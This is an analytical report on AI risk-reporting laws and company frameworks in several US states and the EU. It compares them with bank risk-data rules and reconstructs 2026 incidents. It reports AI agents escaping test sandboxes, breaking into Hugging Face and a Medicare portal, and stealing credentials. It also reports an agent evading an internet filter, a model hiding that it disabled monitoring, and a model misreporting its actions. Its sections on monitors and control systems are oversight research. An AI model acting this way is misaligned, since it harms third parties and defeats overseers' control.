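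The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes one of these gaps by requiring the state to agree to any different schedule a developer requests. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks in New York and so has experience with late risk reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

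The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the newest of the three. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will send their summaries to the state's emergency management agency. The act again mentions the agency's agreement, but its wording leaves unclear whether that agreement covers the schedule itself or only later updates to it.

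Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and its framework and audit duties in 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clause requiring a summary every three months has no start date of its own, so a developer may have to summarise its assessments for Illinois a year before the state requires it to have a framework for making them.

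### Reports at release

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

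Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, except mainly for development or testing. A model used only inside the company therefore never triggers a public report. After a release, the developer doesn't have to report again until it releases another model or substantially modifies the existing one, and each developer's framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. There is therefore no limit on how old the public information on a model can get. Frequent releases keep this from mattering much for the newest models, but customers may use an older one for years, with better tools attached to it.

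### When an incident starts the clock

State laws also require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

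California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert on Monday 1 March 2027. By Friday 5 March, engineers have logs suggesting that a model disabled part of its monitoring and hid the fact. The company finishes its investigation on 19 March and concludes that this was a critical safety incident. The deadline for reporting to New York and Illinois is 8 March, a week after the alert. If the company counts from the end of its investigation, its California deadline is 3 April,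 33 days after the alert. The California text leaves room to argue that the company "discovered" the incident only when the investigation ended, though that argument might fail.

Neither reporting deadline helps if nobody notices the alert. A developer with weak monitoring learns the facts later and so gets a later deadline, which is the opposite of what a supervisor would want.

The definitions also leave out the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet come to harm, so a developer would not have to report it under any of the three laws. California's separate rules for whistleblowers use a wider definition, which includes access to the weights that results in loss of property. A theft could therefore count as an incident under the whistleblower rules even though the company would not have to report it.

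Lawmakers will learn about incidents more slowly than the state offices do. California's office must produce an anonymised report each year from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and the Illinois agency by January 2029. If an office reviews an incident just after finishing one report, the incident won't appear in the next for about a year.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks, release reports and summaries. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, but may require it to work on site and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the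 audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If each audit describes the company on 31 December, takes three months and is published 30 days later, the 2028 report appears at the end of April 2029. Just before the next report appears in April 2030, the latest published audit describes the company as it was 16 months earlier. That delay is acceptable for judging whether the company has sound procedures, but far too long for judging the risk of a particular model.

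### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act regulates providers of the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article as four duties: to evaluate the models, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to secure the models against attack. Providers must report incidents "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

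The numbers come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign. Regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU AI Act, so a company that signs doesn't have to prove compliance another way.

A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's guide, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report covers how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The company must update it as the risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code requires an update at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions, for example when the model hasn't changed or a more capable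 one will replace it within a month.

This combination comes closer to the reasoning behind BCBS 239 than the state laws do. The company has to report when the risk changes, with scheduled updates only as a backstop. But the company decides whether the risk has changed enough to require an early update. If it sees no reason for one and needs a month to prepare the regular update, the AI Office's newest information can be about seven months old.

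The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A company would have to report the theft of weights to the AI Office within five days, even though the American states would not hear about it.

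### What the companies have promised

Companies' own policies add some reports that no law requires. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 commits it to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain how its models' capabilities, the threats it worries about and its safeguards fit together. No other large developer has committed to as clear a schedule. The reports cover the company's risks as a whole, whereas most release reports cover one model. Anthropic also dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short, so a bad Risk Report does not automatically stop development.

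The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on decisions about particular models. Before a model's release, staff write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal group reviews both and advises the company's leaders. Models at the highest capability level, Critical, must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these procedures may change.

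Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly calls for a review before an outside launch once a model reaches a critical capability level. In the first version, from 2024, DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of further training. This is close to Principle 10 of BCBS 239 because it ties the interval to something that changes the risk. A developer that increased its effective compute sixfold in two months would test after two months.

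On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

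Embedded evaluators could reduce the age of risk information more than any of the written reports, because they can see a test result on the day it appears. How much this helps depends on whom they may tell and how soon. Companies that make a voluntary pledge also set those terms, so a worst-case age can't be calculated for the evaluators or the accord's auditor.

A voluntary promise can become legally binding, because in all three states a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. If a company commits to monthly risk reports in that framework, it can be penalised for skipping a month. That gives it a reason to promise less in the framework and put its more ambitious commitments in a separate policy. The laws still forbid it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and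 in good faith.

### The reports compared

The last column gives the worst-case information age (reporting interval plus production time). For the state summaries, it assumes that the developer makes at least one assessment in each period and keeps to the three-month schedule.

| Report | Tied to | When due | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Worst-case information age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal-use summary | Calendar | Every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Nearly 6 months |
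| New York, internal-use summary (from 2027) | Calendar | Every 3 months, or as the office agrees | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Nearly 6 months |
| Illinois, internal-use summary | Calendar | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Emergency management agency | As in New York | Nearly 6 months |
| Illinois, audit (from 2028) | Calendar | Yearly, published within 30 days of receipt | Public, agency, attorney general | As in New York | 13 months plus the length of the audit |
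| Three states, transparency report | Release | Before or at release | Public | As above for each state | No limit |
| EU, model report | Release, change in risk, calendar | Before release, then at least every 6 months for the most capable models | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6 months plus preparation |
| California, incident | Incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority | $1 million per violation | 15 days from discovery |
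| New York and Illinois, incident | Incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | State office or agency, or a suitable authority (in Illinois also the attorney general) | As above for each state | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| EU, incident | Incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | As for the model report | 15 days from awareness |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Calendar | Every 3 to 6 months | Public | None | 6 months plus preparation |
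| OpenAI, capability and safeguard reports | Release | Before release | Internal review group and leaders | None | No limit |
| Google DeepMind, launch review | Release | Before launch, at a critical capability level | Internal reviewers | None | No limit |

The shortest deadlines apply to reports of harm or a loss of control that has already begun, while reports that could show a risk building up arrive months apart. A bank that worked this way would tell its supervisor about a default within three days, but about its growing exposure to the borrower twice a year.

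The American penalties are small for companies this large. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If it skipped all four summaries in a year and each counted as a separate violation, it could be fined at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. In the EU, a provider with €20 billion of turnover could be fined €600 million. The three state laws impose these penalties only on large developers, although the incident deadlines apply to smaller ones too.

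Federal rules may replace some of these state rules. California's and New York's offices may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have already set a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models across the country.

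### Do the rules require an ability or only documents?

The state laws mostly require documents. A developer could meet every quarterly deadline by having a few people collect test results from different teams and paste them into a summary. Under BCBS 239, that kind of manual work is a weakness. The states' reporting rules don't allow an official to give a developer two days to provide the latest hacking test results for every model in internal use.

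Developers can meet the 72-hour incident deadline with very little data. In Illinois, the report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. An engineer who was present could write that in an hour. She would not have to count the running copies of the model, list the systems they could access, or show that earlier versions had behaved normally. A bank supervisor who asked for a bank's exposure to a country would want numbers of that kind.

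Illinois comes closest to having a rule on data. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their release reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then load the summaries of several models into one database. But the act has no equivalent of a bank's data dictionary. If one company counts a hacking test as passed when the model succeeds once in ten attempts, and another requires five successes, their figures would look comparable in the database but wouldn't be. The rule also doesn't cover the test records behind the summaries, so readers can't trace a figure to its source.

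The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This assessment resembles the independent check in Principle 1 of BCBS 239. The auditor could also ask how long the company takes to assemble its risk data, but doesn't have to, because the audit checks compliance with the act, and the act sets no standard for speed.

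Directors have only a minor role in the state laws. In California and Illinois, large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee's warning about a dangerous model could therefore take three months to reach the board without the developer breaking the rule. The laws set no deadline for sending test results to directors.

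The EU goes further by requiring signatories of the code to have processes and resources to track, document and report information about serious incidents throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm adds that the Commission considers it essential for providers to track relevant information continuously before an incident happens. The code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, with senior managers involved where appropriate. A company that did all this well would have much of the capacity that the Basel Committee wanted from banks. But the continuous tracking is meant to support incident reports, and the code doesn't call for companies to show that they can total their risks on demand.

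The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger tool. Under Article 91, it can ask a provider for any information it needs to check compliance and set the deadline for the answer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly if the answer isn't good enough. The Commission could use Article 91 much as the ECB used its fire drill, by asking several developers for the same test results at short notice and recording how long each one took. Article 91 is meant for checking compliance, so a provider could object that a drill has a different purpose. The Commission would have to tie its request to one of the four duties in Article 55, and the duty to assess systemic risks is broad enough to make that plausible.

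## How late did risk information arrive in the AI incidents of 2026?

In the AI incidents of 2026 that have public dates, it took between a few days and several months for outsiders to learn that a company's system had gone beyond its limits. Most involved agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser), and most happened while a developer was testing or training the model.

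The wait consists of a detection delay, from the event until somebody at the developer notices it, and a notice delay, from then until the developer tells the people affected. After detection, the developer also needs time to decide what to do, such as stopping a test, and the agent may still be running during this decision delay.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills in an environment without direct internet access. Agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test tasks. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's summary of the company's forensic findings.

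| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server, and take it offline |
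| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test |
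| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Counting from 11 July, OpenAI's detection delay was eight days and its notice delay was about one day. Hugging Face took only about two days to notice the intruders and shut them out. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that serious alerts would from then on reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

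OpenAI was slower than the eight days suggest, because its staff had seen related behaviour before 11 July. After the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff worked out that agents were passing messages through a shared server and using it to reach other parts of the network, but did not stop the test. On 5 July staff acted the same day, but they closed only the routes the agents had used, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI admitted that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

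In June, the people on call already had the main facts, so faster reporting alone would not have helped much. Similarly, Credit Suisse's staff saw Archegos's breaches for months. But Archegos had broken written limits, whereas OpenAI was still developing rules in August on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate. Without such rules, the person on call has to judge whether a strange event is serious, probably while a test is waiting to finish.

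On 19 July, the decision delay was five and a half hours. That would be quick for a bank's risk committee, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the machines running the test environment.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. Three researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, before the alert on 19 July, and concentrates on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI is therefore the main source for what its staff knew and when, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and much of what it disclosed is unflattering.

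### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but did not know which model was behind them, and it reported the case to the police as an attack by an unknown party. OpenAI had records of its own agents but did not know that they had broken into Hugging Face.

On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, but neither company linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. Three days later, OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face passwords. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and said its investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

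The two companies made the link within a day of comparing passwords, account names and server names, which served the same purpose as a bank's common customer identifier. Hugging Face's incomplete disclosure on 16 July probably helped too, because OpenAI learned from it that there was an intrusion to match.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from that family, which it had since found. The 23 July report was therefore incomplete because OpenAI could not yet identify every running copy of the dangerous models, much as a bank's first total may leave out a subsidiary's loans.

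OpenAI's full report came 36 days after its first public statement. According to The Decoder, METR said a thorough investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. Banks make the same distinction between flash reports and final ones.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented long delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get into another health agency's data, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*, reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

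The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 18 June, which was still the date in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by Australian dates.

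OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only in August, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. So the detection delay was between 43 and 54 days, and the notice delay was between 29 and 40 days. The documents don't separate the time OpenAI spent checking the facts from the time it spent deciding to tell the agency.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to inform people early with partial information. Waiting can avoid a vague warning that wastes an agency's time or starts a false alarm, but OpenAI had told Hugging Face of its suspicions within about a day. Hugging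 Face had already gone public and was looking for the intruder, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion essay, notes some doubt about whether the agent hacked the portal or only read published information. OpenAI's email settles most of that doubt, because it describes a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. According to the email, the agent also read internal files and created one. Even if the agent did no damage, the delay in notifying the government was risky. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server that the government did not, and anyone else who found it could have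 used it.

The government then added its own delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email, or 92 days after the break-in. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September.

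The later Australian inquiries focused on the duty to report. On 12 October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A separate rapid review advised the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027.

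### Anthropic, Google and a later incident at OpenAI

Less is publicly known about the other incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests dated back to April. If the first break-in happened in April, the public learned of it between 91 and 120 days later. Given the timing, OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, in which case most of the wait was a detection delay. If Anthropic already knew about the break-ins, most of the wait was a notice delay.

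Google confirmed in September an incident from May, which puts the delay between three and five months.

OpenAI's next known incident became public much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days, by 25 September. The monitoring it had added after the Hugging Face intrusion could explain the speed, as could pressure from several governments.

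### What was missing in each case

| Incident | Event to notice | Detection delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 8 days | A decision to stop after earlier alerts; a link between the two companies' logs |
| Medicare portal | 83 days | 43 to 54 days | An alert, then a duty to tell |
| Anthropic's tests | Up to 120 days | Unclear | An alert or a duty to tell |
| Google | 3 to 5 months | Unclear | An alert or a duty to tell |
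| OpenAI's training run | At most 5 days | Unclear | No obvious gap in reporting |

The data existed in both well-documented cases. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done at Hugging Face almost to the minute, and it found the Medicare breach in its own records. In June, nothing alerted its staff to those records. OpenAI has since claimed that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

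A legal duty to notify victims would have helped less than the public argument in Australia suggests. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of detection, and OpenAI detected the breach on 12 August, it would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August. That is 26 days sooner than it did, but still 57 days after the break-in. The rule would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company within about a day of the alert. California's 15-day deadline, already in force, would probably not have applied to either case, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling victims was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty.

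### The comparison with 2008

When Lehman failed, banks knew what to ask but were slow to produce the answer. A rule like the ECB's limit of 20 working days shortens that delay. It would not have uncovered the Medicare breach, because in June 2026 OpenAI did not know there was anything to ask about.

But both groups of companies kept their records in a form that was hard to search or combine when they needed an answer. According to Information Age, by early October OpenAI was using around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for misconduct by its agents.

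OpenAI's task was harder than the banks' in that an agent's misconduct may look like ordinary work, while a loan to Lehman is easy to recognise once someone finds the file. But OpenAI's records belonged to one company that had built its systems recently, which made the task easier. Old computers and decades of mergers cannot explain why OpenAI had to search its records afterwards.

### A selected sample

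The incidents with public timelines are a small and unrepresentative sample. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, but the dates are public for only a few of those incidents.

Delays that are still running are missing from the sample. If an agent broke into a server in May 2026 and its developer takes a year to notice, nobody will count the case until 2027. The known detection delays are therefore probably shorter than is typical. But long notice delays may be overrepresented among the cases with detailed records. Reporters and parliaments took more interest in the Medicare breach than they would have in a break-in at a small firm, and the long wait for notice made it a bigger story.

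The sample also can't be used to rank the companies, because a developer that never searches its old records will have no detection delays to report. OpenAI appears most often, but it has searched an unusually large amount of data and published a long report. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it looked.

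## Could AI risk reporting run almost continuously?

AI developers already collect some risk data within seconds, and they could test each new checkpoint automatically within hours or days. But trials with human volunteers still take weeks or months, as do judgements about whether to trust a model. A near-continuous report would therefore mix fresh figures with old ones and would have to show the date of each.

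### How quickly each kind of data can arrive

The table lists the main kinds of risk data a developer holds. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and alignment is how reliably a model does what its developer intends. The times for monitoring, human trials and AI's share of research come from published cases. The other times are rough estimates.

| Data | Time to refresh | What slows it down |
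|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents' actions | Seconds to minutes | Human review of alerts |
| Security and access logs | Minutes to collect, days or weeks to search | Knowing what to look for |
| Alerts about misuse by customers | Minutes for an alert, days for a finding | Telling misuse from legitimate work |
| Automated capability tests on a checkpoint | Hours to a few days | Long tasks, checking the scores |
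| AI's share of research work | Weeks | Rating records of past work |
| Expert red-teaming | Weeks | Experts' time |
| Judgement about alignment | Weeks to months | No agreed test |
| Human trials | Months | Laboratory work and analysis |

Agent monitoring is the fastest. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before the agent took it, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or nearly 700 a day.

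Another Anthropic system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week for further automated checks. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees at most about one in a million. Anthropic could report these counts every day, but they would include only what the automated monitors had caught.

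OpenAI announced time limits for its staff and software in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

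In November OpenAI added Control Room, which stops a running model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If everyone meets these targets, a misbehaving agent can continue for about an hour after the software first detects it. In July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion five and a half hours after an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

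Computers write security and access logs as events happen, so a developer can collect them within minutes. Searching them is slower, because staff must know what to look for. OpenAI was still improving its collection and monitoring of these logs in August, and in the autumn it was searching old records for misconduct that no alert had caught.

Misuse alerts come from software that scans customers' requests for warning signs, such as attempts to write malware. An alert can appear within minutes, but an investigator may need days to tell a criminal from a security researcher. The raw count can also mislead directors. If a model's users double and alerts rise by half, alerts per user fall by a quarter.

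A developer can run many automated capability tests in parallel, so a full set takes about as long as its longest task, plus the time to check the scores. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically plan such tests during training and both before and after deployment. Computing cost is probably a smaller obstacle to frequent testing than the staff time needed to look into odd results.

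AI's share of a developer's research is a newer indicator. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes it as one of three measures for the public to track, along with how well developers oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic rates its work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task while a human supervises. Claude reached AL4 in under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and in 26% by August. A reader relying on the February figure in August would have missed nearly all of that increase.

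Anthropic published the August share on 17 September. Its figures on computing power covered a single week ending on 20 July, so they were already 59 days old. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measures and have outside evaluators monitor them.

These figures are less solid than a count of blocked actions. Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk. Asking staff how much AI speeds them up may be no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February Risk Report, cites earlier research in which METR struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Outsiders have even less information. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how the public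 evidence on AI research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### What stays slow

An expert red-teamer has to learn how a new model behaves before she can find attacks that nobody thought of. Developers can automate part of this work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to contact, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This constantly tests the barriers against current models, but it is less informative about a model more capable than its testers.

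Developers can also score alignment tests quickly, but somebody has to decide what the scores mean. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on such tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead without asking for permission, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An automated report could have shown both drops, but people would still have had to decide how large a drop should stop a release.

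Human trials are the slowest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do the kind of laboratory work used to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial gave 153 participants five tasks. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session.

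Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or hindered slightly.

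A larger trial would give a clearer answer but probably take more time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, a trial would need around 400 people in each group. The laboratory work would also be hard to shorten. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, and to pass the cell-culture task they had to keep cells healthy through three successive transfers to fresh containers.

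On-screen tests are much faster than laboratory trials, but a quarterly on-screen score would be a poor substitute for a trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on a set of on-screen biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no gain of that size. The two studies used different tasks and people, so their results don't contradict each other. A report could give both, stating how old the trial result is and which models the trial covered.

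### A reporting pipeline, step by step

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every week and wants its directors to know within two days whether the new version has crossed a risk limit. It needs a register that lists every model and checkpoint, where each copy is running, which tools it can use and who is responsible for it. Without that register, a report can be accurate about every model it covers and still omit a dangerous one, as happened with OpenAI's first shutdown report after the Hugging Face intrusion.

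OpenAI's Control Room is a partial version of such a register. According to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, it launched on 9 November 2026. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before the model answers. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers, though in early November that rule covered only research on frontier models and OpenAI was still extending it.

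A risk report could handle gaps in the same way, treating any checkpoint without a recent test result as over the limit until someone tests it. Otherwise a team could keep a model off the list of problems by not testing it. The register should also include models that only the company's own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released externally and, in some cases, models in internal use, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

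The developer then needs common definitions, or its figures will not be comparable. OpenAI ran into this problem when it proposed shared limits on the capabilities of AI systems around the end of November 2026. It suggested basing them on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

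A developer can calculate perplexity for every checkpoint with little computation, which makes it attractive for frequent reporting. But laboratories that split text into tokens differently, or test on different texts, will get different figures for equally good models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

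A useful lineage record would name the checkpoint that produced each result, its tools and instructions, the number of attempts, the version of the grading software and the date. It would also state whether the developer had switched off any safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may get the same score as one that can't do it. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR received both the final checkpoint and a version that OpenAI called "railfree".

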